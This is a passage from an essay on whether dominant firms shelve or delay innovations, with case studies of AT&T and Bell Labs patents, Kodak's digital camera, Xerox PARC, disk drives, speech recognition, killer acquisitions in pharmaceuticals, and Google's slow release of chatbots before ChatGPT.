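To measure how much inventors built on Bell's patents, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited them. They used 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949, so that the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell patented. They matched each to other patents from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations up to 1949. Until 1954 inventors cited the two groups equally often. In 1955, when companies could already have known that free licences were coming, Bell's patents began to receive more citations than the matched patents. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

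From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 per cent more than they otherwise would have. The increase per patent was small, from about 0.115 citations a year to 0.135, but it adds up to roughly 1,000 extra citations across all the freed patents. Four companies already had agreements with Bell, so the free licences did not affect them, and they did not cite its patents more often. A general boom in electronics is therefore unlikely to have caused the increase.

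Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 per cent of the increase. Their citations of Bell's patents rose by 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had licensed its patents for between 1 and 6 per cent of the sale price of a product, and charged less to companies that could offer useful patents in exchange, which small inventors seldom could. The cost and trouble of striking a deal probably deterred them, since Bell was willing to license many of these patents. The 17 per cent increase is therefore a better measure of how much ordinary licensing terms hold others back than of deliberate shelving.

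Almost all the new inventions were outside telecommunications, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles. Competitors could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but the companies that ran most of the country's telephone lines still bought their equipment from Western Electric. A witness told Congress that a right to manufacture was useless without a market to sell in. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, confirms that the increase was lasting but limited to other industries.

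Bell itself cited its old patents slightly less after the decree, which offset only a small part of the gain elsewhere. It maintained its research spending but shifted the work towards telecommunications, the only business still open to it.

### The 1984 breakup

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, making much the same complaints as in 1949. AT&T settled in January 1982 and agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms on 1 January 1984. These firms had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and could not make equipment. Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

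Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted (margin of error 7 to 31 per cent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year from 1982 to 1990. Inventors also pursued a wider range of approaches and were active in about 9 per cent more of the narrow categories that the Patent Office uses to classify telecommunications.

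After the breakup, Bell's successor companies filed about 24 per cent fewer patents than they otherwise would have, but other companies more than made up the difference. The number of the successors' most important inventions did not fall, though many people had feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs.

Other changes in the 1980s, such as the spread of personal computers, might explain part of the increase. Watzinger and Schnitzer checked for changes in regulation and patent law, and found that research spending in the industry also jumped after the breakup. They applied a similar method to the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport to shut out competing refiners. They found about 15 per cent more patents in oil-related technologies.

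These results provide little evidence about shelving in the strict sense. AT&T would probably have already patented any finished inventions it was shelving in 1984, so a count of new patents would miss them. The study instead captures inventions that other companies had not made while AT&T controlled access to customers.

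## Kodak and Xerox: inventors that lost the market

AT&T could keep answering machines off its lines because it owned the lines. Kodak and Xerox also held some things back, but they couldn't stop other companies from selling digital cameras and personal computers. They are probably the most famous examples of companies that wasted their own inventions. In the popular versions of their stories, Kodak hid the digital camera to protect its film, and Xerox invented the modern personal computer and then ignored it.

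### The camera Kodak did not sell

Kodak sold cameras cheaply so that people would keep buying film, which earned most of its profit. In 1975 Steven Sasson, a young Kodak engineer, finished a portable camera that used no film. It captured images with a charge-coupled device, a chip from Bell Labs that turns light into electrical signals, and recorded them on a cassette tape for viewing on a television. It weighed eight pounds and was about the size of a toaster, according to *Steven J. Sasson*, a profile by RPI, where he had studied.

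Competitors could read how Kodak's digital camera worked from December 1978, when the Patent Office granted the patent the company had applied for in 1977. A headline in Digital Camera World's *Kodak didn’t want you to see this* nevertheless claims that Kodak kept the camera secret for 25 years. Kodak did forbid Sasson to talk about it in public or show it to outsiders, according to NextShark's *Why the Man Who Invented the Digital Camera in 1975 Was Forced*.

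Sasson presented the camera to senior managers several times, but they decided not to sell it. According to *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a history of Kodak's attempts to find new businesses, the managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television, and they thought the pictures were too coarse and the camera too expensive. The camera recorded 10,000 pixels, while a frame of 35-millimetre film held the equivalent of about 10 million.

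Sony's experience suggests they were right. In 1981 it demonstrated an electronic still camera, the Mavica, with 279,300 pixels and an expected price of about $660. Sony took another six years to bring the camera to market, at an American price of $4,000. Most film cameras in use at the time had cost less than $50 and took much sharper pictures.

Kodak's managers knew that film would not last. In *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, an earlier draft of their study, Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) found that Kodak forecast as early as 1978 that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s. Digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002. In the late 1970s, Sasson's supervisor asked Douglass Harvey, the head of the division, whether to keep working on the camera. Harvey replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail," and Kodak continued to fund the research.

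There is better evidence of shelving from the late 1980s. In 1987 Kodak released equipment for recording, displaying and sending electronic pictures, but it never sold the camera it had developed to go with them. Two years later Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, built a camera much closer to modern ones, which compressed its pictures and stored them on memory cards. According to Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975*, which retells a New York Times interview with Sasson, Kodak's marketing staff told him that they could sell the camera but would not, because it would take sales from film.

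This is one engineer's memory after a quarter of a century, but the motive is the one Arrow's replacement effect predicts. The delay lasted only until 1991, when Kodak launched the DCS, a digital camera for professionals that used the body of a Nikon film camera. The DCS models cost between $20,000 and $25,000, and Kodak had sold 974 by 1994. Those sales suggest that few people would have bought the 1989 camera.

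### Digital products that still needed film

Kodak looked for digital products that would keep people buying film. With the Photo CD, introduced in 1992, customers still took pictures on film, and the shop that developed them also supplied a disc of high-resolution scans. Kodak hoped the scans would be sharp enough to make competitors' digital cameras look unacceptable. Its Cineon system similarly let Hollywood studios shoot on film and edit on computers. The 2022 draft describes managers who had no clear plan for making money from digital products and so tried to postpone the change in their most profitable markets. They behaved much like the receipt company that offers phone receipts only to shops that keep buying paper.

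Kodak was selling fully digital cameras at the same time. The QuickTake 100, which it made for Apple, went on sale in 1994 and sold 80,000 units in its first year, far more than all digital cameras sold until then. Also in 1994, Kodak set up a separate digital division, an arrangement Christensen would later recommend.

It is hard to establish how much all this cost. Kodak spent $28.7 billion on research and development between 1966 and 2006, more than 5 per cent of its revenue, but that also covered film, copiers and medicines. The best guide to the cost of its digital work is a 1992 estimate by Ty Govatos, a securities analyst, that electronic photography was causing operating losses of $200 million to $400 million a year. Govatos called it a "10-year panic" and complained that Kodak was doing too much about digital photography, though the company has since become famous for doing too little.

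Kodak was the leading seller of digital cameras in the United States in 2004 and 2005, and industry observers ranked it third in the world, behind Canon and Sony. But its digital photography business did not break even until 2003, 28 years after Sasson's prototype.

Business Insider writes that Kodak earned billions from its patent on the digital camera before it expired in 2007. Most of that money must have come from patents later than the one on Sasson's first camera, because a patent filed in 1977 would have expired by 1997, and worldwide sales of digital cameras did not reach a million a year until 1999. Vinokurova and Kapoor give no total, but they confirm that Kodak required other camera makers to license its basic digital patents and that this income became important as film sales fell. Licensing a technology to competitors is not suppression in Saunders and Levine's sense.

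### Shih's argument: no equal profit to move into

Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003 and now teaches at Harvard Business School, thinks the usual story is wrong about both the managers and the problem they faced. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016), he writes that senior managers constantly tracked how fast digital media was replacing film. In his view, their problem was that they could not find another business as profitable as film.

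Film was profitable because it was hard to make. Factories coated a wide plastic sheet with as many as 24 layers of chemicals while it moved at 300 feet a minute, then cut and packed it, all in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to compete seriously with Kodak. Digital cameras used general-purpose electronics that suppliers sold to anyone, so a good engineer could buy the parts and assemble a camera. By the end of 1998 more than 70 firms had entered the market. Competition pushed prices down, and Kodak's century of experience with film gave it little advantage.

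In the worked example, the monopolist launches after a rival arrives and faces only that one entrant. When dozens of firms can enter, each firm's revenue from the new product is little more than its costs. Kodak lost most of its profit even though it was right to launch.

Film also became more expensive to make as sales fell. Film deteriorates, so Kodak could not make a large batch and store it for years. Shih recalls one type of film that sold less in a year than a single production roll yielded. Smaller batches raised the cost of each film, but dropping a slow-selling type pushed the professionals who used it towards digital cameras. Cinema film kept the factories busy until cinemas switched to digital projectors, and Kodak then could not cut its costs quickly enough.

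Shih has a stake in this account, and he was also one of the 23 former Kodak employees whom Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed, so the two accounts are not fully independent. But Polaroid, Kodak's main competitor in instant photography, had the same worry before anyone knew the outcome. When its chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, was asked about digital imaging in 1997, he said, "I think there's revenue there, but I am not sure about profit." Kodak's chief executive, George Fisher, held merger talks in the mid-1990s with companies including Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Xerox, which suggests that he doubted Kodak's future as an independent company.

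Shih concedes that managers failed to see how badly digital photography would hurt printing. Kodak expected people to print their digital pictures at home and hoped to profit from the ink as it once had from film. It hired Antonio Perez, a former Hewlett-Packard executive, as chief executive in 2005 and launched its own inkjet printers in 2007. Apple introduced the iPhone that year, and smartphones soon made separate cameras unnecessary for most people and let them share pictures without printing them. The printers used up cash while Kodak was paying to close its film factories, and the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

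### Why Fujifilm survived

Like Kodak, Fujifilm made digital cameras and lost its film sales to digital photography. Shih credits its survival to using its skills outside photography. Making film requires expertise in complex organic chemistry and in coating surfaces evenly at high speed, and Fujifilm applied that expertise to other products made of complex materials. It also moved into medicines and cosmetics.

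Kodak had tried something very similar. In 1988 it paid $5.1 billion for Sterling Drug, partly to find medical uses for the 500,000 chemical compounds its film research had produced. Kodak borrowed to pay for the purchase, and one sympathetic analyst thought the venture might take ten years to succeed. By 1991 Kodak's health division, which included Sterling, was earning 26 per cent of the company's profit. But the debt left too little money for research on new medicines, and Fisher later said that only film generated enough cash to support other businesses, though not enough to support all of them.

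Kodak chose to focus on photography, selling Sterling's businesses in 1994 and spinning off its chemicals subsidiary, Eastman Chemical, around the same time. Eastman Chemical became a major manufacturer of chemicals and plastics. Kodak had therefore given up the kind of businesses that might have sustained it as film declined, about seven years before film sales began to fall.

Kodak would have struggled to justify the opposite choice in 1994. Shih points out that following Fujifilm would have meant abandoning one of the best consumer businesses in the world while it still earned billions. Diversifying could also have failed, since Kodak spent two decades on office copiers and barely broke even despite excellent machines.

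Fujifilm is only one case, and other differences between the companies may have helped it. Still, it succeeded by finding other uses for its chemistry, and there is little sign that it adopted digital photography faster or more willingly than Kodak did. When an incumbent's old profits are disappearing, its survival can depend on something other than how readily it adopts the new technology.

### What Xerox sold

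Kodak made a mistake that helped to create Xerox when it turned down a partnership in the 1950s to sell the 914, a new plain-paper copier. The copier's maker, Haloid, was a small company later renamed Xerox. General Electric and IBM also turned it down. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) quotes the consultants who advised IBM that the 914 had "no future in the office-copying-equipment market". The machine cost about $2,000 to make, while a typical office copier sold for $300.

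Haloid solved the problem by renting the machine. A customer paid $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and four cents for each additional copy. Customers made about 2,000 copies a day, so they paid roughly $1,600 over a month of 20 working days, and the machine soon covered its cost. Revenue grew by 41 per cent a year for a dozen years. Xerox learned from this to sell complete systems of its own design to large organisations, through its own sales force, and to make money on every copy.

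In 1970 Xerox opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California to lead its move into computers. Its researchers had generous budgets and few restrictions. Within a few years they had built the Alto, a personal computer with a graphical interface, which let users work with pictures and windows on a screen instead of typing commands. They also invented the laser printer and Ethernet, a way to connect computers in the same building.

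Xerox's success with the laser printer, which it put on sale in 1977, is missing from the popular story. The printer was fast and expensive and produced large numbers of pages, so Xerox could sell it the way it sold copiers, and it became a large and profitable business.

Xerox never launched the Alto as a commercial product, and resistance from senior executives delayed other products based on PARC's computers. The Star, a computer with a graphical interface, reached the market in 1981 at $16,995. A system for three users, with the network and a shared printer, cost more than $100,000. Xerox sold the Star the way it had successfully sold copiers, but the approach failed. Customers had to buy everything from Xerox and could not add other companies' equipment or software. IBM's personal computer also came out in 1981, and an industry selling compatible parts and programs soon grew up around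 it.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that Xerox's success with copiers taught its managers to judge any technology by how well it fitted the copier business model. Xerox was also under pressure in copiers during the 1970s, when an antitrust case by the Federal Trade Commission made it license its patents and Kodak, IBM and several Japanese companies entered the market. David Kearns, later Xerox's chief executive, recalled that when Kodak's copier appeared, it was as if an atomic bomb had fallen on the company. Managers under that pressure may well have had little attention to spare for an unproven market in office computers.

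### What left with the staff

Robert Metcalfe, who had invented Ethernet at PARC, grew impatient with Xerox's indecision, left in January 1979 and founded 3Com that June. Xerox licensed its four Ethernet patents to him for a single payment of $1,000. It charged so little because it wanted to connect its printers to computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation, and for that it needed Ethernet to become a common standard. Xerox, Digital and Intel then published the standard together. Metcalfe later sold Ethernet cards for IBM personal computers, a market that did not exist when Xerox granted the licence.

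Charles Geschke and John Warnock worked at PARC on Interpress, software that told printers how to draw text and pictures on a page. For more than a year they tried to persuade Xerox to make it an open standard. Robert Adams, who ran the printing division, could not see how Xerox would make money from giving it away. Geschke and Warnock left and founded Adobe, whose PostScript language did the same job for any manufacturer's printer. Interpress is the closest to a shelved technology among those that left Xerox, because Xerox had working software that others would have used and kept it for its own machines.

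Chesbrough, a management scholar, tried to find every company that had left Xerox's research centres with both a technology and at least one member of staff. *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities*, Chesbrough's 2002 article, counts 35 between 1979 and 1998. Xerox at first let them go without much of a plan. It later made separate arrangements for each, then set up an internal venture capital fund, and finally kept only the companies that fitted its strategy. Some, including 3Com, also raised money from outside investors, and 3Com got its first $1 million that way in 1981. Documentum, which helped companies manage large flows of documents, started under Xerox's fund. Xerox still owned more than 30 per cent when Documentum's shares began trading in 1996, and the whole company was worth $323 million at the end of the first day.

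In June 2000, 3Com and Adobe, two of the 35 companies, were together worth about two and a half times as much as Xerox, the company they had left. The stock market valued 3Com at about $17 billion, Adobe at more than $15 billion and Xerox at roughly $13 billion.

That comparison exaggerates what Xerox lost. Technology share prices were then near the peak of the internet boom. The two companies' value also reflected nearly twenty years of their own work, and they had succeeded by doing things Xerox probably would not have done. Adobe's founders first planned to sell complete publishing systems, much as Xerox would have, and did not switch to licensing software until Steve Jobs of Apple asked for the software alone.

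Other spin-offs did badly. Metaphor sold complete systems for searching company databases, and IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in. LiveWorks sold electronic whiteboards and closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom blame both failures on staying too close to Xerox's approach, but they picked these cases from the 35 as illustrations. Knowing that a company succeeded also makes it easy to conclude that its approach was right.

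In *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, Chesbrough finds that the spin-offs tended to perform worse when Xerox held a larger stake or the chief executive came from Xerox, and better when venture investors sat on the board. Xerox's influence may have held the companies back. It could also be that venture investors chose companies that already looked promising, and Xerox was left with large stakes in those that nobody else wanted.

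### The four questions

| Technology | Worked at a fair price? | Managers knew the threat? | Chose not to sell or license? | Others could go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak's 1975 camera | No | Yes, as a distant one | Yes | Yes |
| Kodak's 1989 camera | For a few professionals, perhaps | Yes | For about two years | Yes |
| Kodak's later digital cameras | Yes, by the late 1990s | Yes | No | Yes, under licence |
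| Xerox's laser printer | Yes | Little threat | No | Yes |
| Xerox's Alto and Star | Too expensive for most offices | Little threat | Until 1981 | Yes |
| Ethernet | Yes | Little threat | No | Yes, under licence |
| Interpress | Yes | Little threat | Yes, outside its own systems | Yes, by writing their own |

Shelving digital cameras explains very little of Kodak's decline. Managers were right that the 1975 camera was not ready, though they seem to have held back a later one for about two years at the end of the 1980s. Even if Kodak had sold the 1989 camera at once, the chips would still have become cheap and dozens of firms would have entered the market. Its managers made costly mistakes, especially over printing, but the main problem was that no photography business open to them was as profitable as film.

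Xerox's managers neglected some of PARC's work and tried to sell the rest in a way that suited copiers. Fear of losing copier sales is a poor explanation for this, since personal computers and networks hardly threatened copiers. The popular claim that Xerox "fumbled the future" fits the Star but not the laser printer, and it wrongly implies that the Ethernet licence was an accident.

Xerox could not have kept these technologies to itself for long because, as Gilbert argued, a dominant firm cannot afford to keep every knowledgeable employee. Metcalfe, Geschke and Warnock all left within about four years, each time with enough knowledge to start a competitor or create a new market.

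## How much slower incumbents move: disk drives, speech recognition and drugs

Measuring how much slower incumbents usually are requires a list of nearly every firm in an industry, including forgotten ones, rather than famous cases such as Kodak and Xerox. Such lists exist for disk drives, speech recognition and drugs.

### Two years late in disk drives

Igami's study of disk drives uses *DISK/TREND Reports*, an annual directory that covered 178 drive makers between 1977 and 1999. About half of the firms that made one size of drive ever launched the next, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. Igami found that incumbents were half as likely as entrants to launch a new size in any given year, after adjusting for region, company type and the number of competitors.

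Incumbents might lag because they are protecting old sales or because new products cost them more to develop, but the motive to preempt rivals should make them faster. Igami modelled the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998 to separate these influences. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so they competed for the same buyers.

Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes, and therefore how much of its old business an incumbent would lose by launching the new drive. Igami also estimated production costs from prices, assuming that each firm chose its most profitable output. Nobody had published what it cost a firm to start making the new drives, so Igami inferred this from what firms did. In the model, a maker of old drives decides each year whether to carry on, leave the industry or pay a one-off cost to add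 the new size, while a newcomer decides whether to pay to enter. All of them look ahead and allow for what their rivals will probably do. Igami then searched for the launch costs that made the firms' actual decisions most likely.

Igami then simulated the industry's history again, removing one influence at a time. To remove cannibalisation, he split each incumbent into two independent companies, one selling old drives and the other free to launch new ones without regard to the first company's losses. To remove preemption, he had firms ignore how their own launches affected their rivals. In another run, he gave incumbents and entrants the same launch cost. The 2013 draft measures the gap as the share of entrants that had launched by each year minus the share of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

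| Version of the industry | Gap between entrants and incumbents (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 10.32 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.27 |
| No preemption | 16.45 |
| Same launch cost for both | 51.73 |

Cannibalisation accounts for roughly half the gap. Igami's draft puts its share at 51 per cent or more, although the figures in the table give 49. The published version raises the estimate to at least 57 per cent.

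Preemption sped incumbents up, and without it the gap would have been 59 per cent wider. In the model, the yearly chance that an incumbent would launch peaked at 37 per cent around 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1 per cent. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives and another could not expect to earn back its launch cost, so an incumbent that had missed the rush would usually never launch.

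Incumbents lagged even though launching cost them an estimated $1.99 billion, against $4.60 billion for entrants. This cost advantage is the least secure of the findings. The entrants' figure includes the cost of getting into the business, and a firm that left could recover about $4 billion. The part specific to the new drive might therefore be only $0.6 billion, in which case entrants were better at the innovation itself. The comparison also depends on how heavily firms discount future profits. Igami assumed that a dollar next year was worth 88 cents today. At 82 cents, the estimated cost of launching is higher for incumbents than for entrants. The draft gives no margins of error for these costs.

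The model also assumes that every firm forecasts demand correctly, so managers in it cannot underrate a technology as Christensen described. A firm that overlooked the new market would appear in the model to have high launch costs. Incumbents' estimated costs were low, which is some evidence that this mistake was not widespread.

### What would have made incumbents faster

Igami also simulated several policies and found the industry's actual history hard to improve on. In 1986 Rodime, the first company to make 3.5-inch drives in volume, patented the whole idea of a drive that size. Several competitors paid for licences before an appeals court ruled some of the patent's claims invalid in 1995. In one simulation, a court unexpectedly enforces the patent in 1988, leaving Rodime as the only maker of the new drives. The total benefit to buyers and firms up to 1998, minus launch costs, would then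 have been 48 per cent lower.

The result was very different when the simulated government announced before 1981 that only the first firms to launch could make the new drives. Seven of the eleven simulated incumbents launched immediately, so they were evidently able to move at once when waiting would have shut them out. The total benefit up to 1998 rose by 0.5 per cent because fewer firms paid to develop the same product, but the draft's figures imply a loss of about 5 per cent when later years are included.

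Paying all of the incumbents' launch costs raised the peak number of firms making both sizes from five to eight, but it lowered the total benefit by 4.8 per cent. The extra launches came while the market was still small, and they added little for buyers once four or five firms were competing. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016) reached a similar number by studying mergers in the same industry from 1996 to 2015, when about a dozen global drive makers consolidated into three. Its simulations suggest that regulators should stop mergers once five or fewer firms remain.

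Other evidence also suggests that concern for existing sales affected firms' choices. *Model exit in a vertically differentiated market* (Ruebeck, 2005) found that competition from a disk-drive maker's own other drives had a more robust effect on product withdrawals than competition from rivals' drives. A 1993 study by Rebecca Henderson found that cannibalisation made established makers of silicon-printing machines reluctant to innovate. Henderson and Clark had described these same firms as investing heavily and still losing their lead, so reluctance and poor design may both have played a part.

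Drive makers broadly agreed on what the next size would be, so Igami's study measures how quickly firms launched a product they already expected, not how quickly they invented things or whether they hid inventions. The estimate of 57 per cent comes from a case where the new product served the same customers as the old one, and the figure should be lower where a technology opens new markets. The delay did little harm to buyers, because entrants were selling the smaller drives in the meantime.

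### Waiting for start-ups in speech recognition

Gans argued that an incumbent can sensibly wait and then license or buy whatever technology succeeds. Marx, Gans and Hsu (2014), in *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies*, tested this on companies that developed speech recognition software and equipment. They used about 15,000 pages of trade journals and a history of the industry to follow 579 firms from 1952 to 2010. They recorded whether each firm competed, by selling its own products to users, or cooperated, by licensing its technology or selling the company on good terms.

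Potential partners had good reason to be cautious. In 1982 the National Bureau of Standards complained that nearly every seller claimed 99 per cent accuracy, so buyers could not tell good systems from bad ones.

Marx and colleagues identified three speech recognition technologies that worked badly at first and then improved. One was software that ran without special chips. Another was "word-spotting", which listened for a few key words and ignored everything else. The third let users speak freely instead of choosing from a fixed list of phrases. The researchers counted 118 firms as pioneers because they adopted one of these within three years of its introduction. At entry, the pioneers' systems recognised about half as many words as other firms' systems. The pioneers also had lower sales per employee at first, but later overtook the other firms.

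Vlingo, a speech recognition pioneer, built a phone app that turned free-form speech into text messages and searches. Its co-founder Michael Phillips said the app was worth running at a loss because it proved to phone makers that the technology worked and that customers would like it. Once the phone makers had signed licences, Vlingo cut back its consumer product.

Only about 15 of the 118 pioneers (12.7 per cent) began by competing and later switched to cooperating, compared with about 36 of the 461 other firms (7.8 per cent). The effect looks larger among firms that began by competing, where adopting one of the three technologies made a switch about four times as likely. It was at least as strong when Marx and colleagues left out acquisitions and counted only licensing.

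But pioneers were also less likely to cooperate from the beginning and stay with it (21 per cent, against 36 per cent of other firms). Including firms that switched to cooperation later, about 34 per cent of pioneers settled on it, compared with 44 per cent of other firms. Incumbents therefore had a chance to catch up through licences and purchases, but they could not count on it.

Marx and colleagues warn that their results do not establish cause. A start-up with ambitious founders, for example, might be more likely both to try an unproven technology and to change its strategy. They also chose the three technologies knowing how they had turned out, which avoids the trouble Christensen had with predictions but makes the pattern less useful to a manager deciding today. And the study counted a licence as cooperation whoever bought it, so some of the partners were probably not incumbents in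 speech recognition.

Speech recognition was also unusually balanced between competing with incumbents and partnering with them. Patents protected a start-up's technology well enough for it to negotiate safely, and start-ups could afford to sell directly to users. Marx and colleagues think disk drives favoured competition, because rivals could easily copy a drive and a start-up could hire a contractor to manufacture its own. Drug start-ups usually need a large partner, because few can pay for clinical trials and a sales force.

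The study does not track what buyers did with the technology afterwards. In a footnote, the researchers suggest that incumbents are willing to wait only because they can make a deal later, and that without that option they might buy threatening technologies "just to put them on the shelf".

### Buying a competing drug to end it

The American drug company Questcor sold Acthar, a hormone treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions, and had a monopoly on that type of treatment. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor still in development, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused Questcor of thwarting a challenge to its monopoly.

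*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) measures how common such purchases are. It uses a database that tracks drug projects even when their owner changes, which shows what happened to them after an acquisition. The sample contains 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. A project "overlapped" with the buyer's portfolio if the buyer had a drug or project for the same disease that worked in the same way, for example if both were calcium channel blockers for high blood pressure. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped.

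The researchers then checked whether each project showed any sign of progress in a given year, such as a new trial or patent application. After allowing for differences between projects, the yearly chance of such a sign was 17.5 per cent if the buyer had no overlapping drug and 13.4 per cent if it did, a relative drop of 23.4 per cent. The study's standard error implies a range of about 2 to 45 per cent for that drop.

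The drop occurred where Arrow's replacement effect should be strongest. In markets with few existing drugs of the same kind, projects with an overlapping buyer were 36 per cent less likely to progress than those with a non-overlapping buyer. In more crowded markets there was no significant difference. The drop also seemed smaller when the buyer's own patent was about to expire and the buyer had less profit left to protect, but that result came from a small sample and changed with the statistical method.

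A buyer can have honest reasons to stop work on a drug, and the researchers tested several of them.

| Innocent explanation | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers kept only the best of several projects | No drop when the target had a single project | A larger drop |
| Buyers developed the drugs more slowly | Work continues later | The difference came from projects that never progressed again |
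| Buyers wanted the technology | Buyers' later drugs resemble the purchased one | No closer in chemistry than their earlier drugs |
| Buyers wanted the scientists | Inventors stay and do well | 22 per cent joined the buyer, and their patenting fell by about 30 per cent |
| The projects were already failing | Earlier decline or a low price | Neither |

Companies also seemed to arrange these deals to avoid attention. US law requires them to report acquisitions above a certain value before completing them. Purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below that threshold, while other purchases did not. Of the projects in deals just below the threshold, 1.8 per cent reached the market, compared with 9.1 per cent just above it. Judging by those percentages, the groups were probably small, perhaps one drug out of 56 and six out of 66. The clustering is better evidence, because companies have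 little other reason to aim for that price.

### How many purchases were innocent

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how many acquisitions were killers by assuming that a killer acquirer never develops the drug and that every other overlapping buyer develops it at the normal rate of 17.5 per cent. The average development rate for overlapping purchases was 13.4 per cent, which implies that 23.4 per cent of them were killers. Since overlapping purchases were 22.7 per cent of the total, killers were 5.3 per cent of all acquisitions. If the normal rate is instead that of projects nobody bought, 19.9 per cent, killers were 7.4 per cent of all acquisitions. These shares amount to between 46 and 63 acquisitions a year.

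On these figures, about 93 to 95 per cent of drug acquisitions were not made to shelve the acquired drug. When the buyer already had a competing drug or project, the share was still between two-thirds and three-quarters. These purchases can still harm patients, because a buyer that finishes developing the drug will not price it to compete hard with its own.

Cunningham and colleagues treat their estimate as a minimum. Some companies that buy a drug to kill it may continue a little development for a while, and other buyers' experience with similar drugs may help them enough to hide part of the effect. But the estimate could also overstate how often companies buy drugs intending to kill them. A company might buy a drug in good faith and later find that it is not worth finishing because it would mostly take sales from the company's existing drug. The estimate counts some of these cases as deliberate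 killing. Patients lose the drug either way, but a regulator looking for bad intentions would not find them in these cases.

If regulators had blocked every overlapping purchase, and those projects had then progressed as often as projects nobody bought, about 13 more drug projects a year would have continued in development, an increase of about 4 per cent. Most would probably still have failed. Founders may also start drug companies partly because they hope to sell them, so a ban could lead to fewer new projects. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the net effect on society is unclear, though they doubt that letting incumbents buy projects and shut them down is the best way to encourage inventors.

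Cunningham and colleagues also cite two studies in which mergers reduced innovation, and another in which companies innovated more after a multinational bought them.

### Beyond drugs

Killing a drug project can protect an incumbent because a patent covers the particular molecule and finishing development is expensive. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, killer acquisitions would disappear if development cost nothing, since any owner would then finish the product. A start-up's software is usually cheaper to complete, and its engineers can often leave and build something similar, as Xerox's engineers did. Buying one software start-up should therefore protect an incumbent less than buying one drug project.

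Purchases by large technology companies are also harder to study, because no equivalent of the drug database tracks unfinished software projects from one owner to the next. Technology companies also often buy start-ups to hire their teams, so closing a start-up's app is weak evidence that the buyer wanted to remove a competitor. That motive was less likely in the drug acquisitions, where most inventors left.

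In 2020, Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales made an early attempt to measure the damage by looking for "kill zones", areas of business where investors stop funding new companies after a technology giant has bought an entrant. If kill zones exist, counting discontinued products would miss most of the harm, because the lost products would have come from companies that never got started. Luís Cabral, an economist at New York University, warned the same year that stricter merger rules could also discourage innovation in these industries. By February 2020 the FTC was using its investigative powers to examine a decade of acquisitions by large technology companies.

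## Google and the language model

Google could not stop others from building language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, because its own researchers had published the design that modern ones use. A drug company, by contrast, can end a competing project by buying it, because a patent covers the molecule. Google could decide only when to release its own products. It waited, and OpenAI, a much smaller company, reached the public first with ChatGPT. Showalter and Edelson count this as a third case of "captured innovation", alongside AT&T and IBM.

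### From the transformer to Gemini

Google researchers proposed the transformer in 2017. A transformer is a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that works out how the words in a passage relate to one another. It processes the whole passage at once instead of word by word, so many chips can share the training and a developer can train on far more text in the same time. Because Google published the design, any company with enough chips and data could build on it.

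OpenAI released its first GPT model the next year. Google also used the design in BERT, a 2018 model that outsiders could download. It was more guarded with its chatbots, describing Meena in January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 but launching neither as a product. The engineers who led the work on LaMDA quit in frustration in 2021, according to Showalter and Edelson. By 2023, everyone who wrote the transformer paper had also left Google. In 2022, outsiders got some idea of what LaMDA could do when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly claimed that it was sentient.

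OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. In December the New York Times reported that Google had declared a "code red". *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, later denied this but said he had asked teams "to move with urgency". Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back in 2019, returned to help.

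Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, planned to show a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's technology the next day, according to Search Engine Land. The Bard announcement included a sample answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost $100 billion of market value in the 48 hours after journalists reported the error. Bard opened to users in March.

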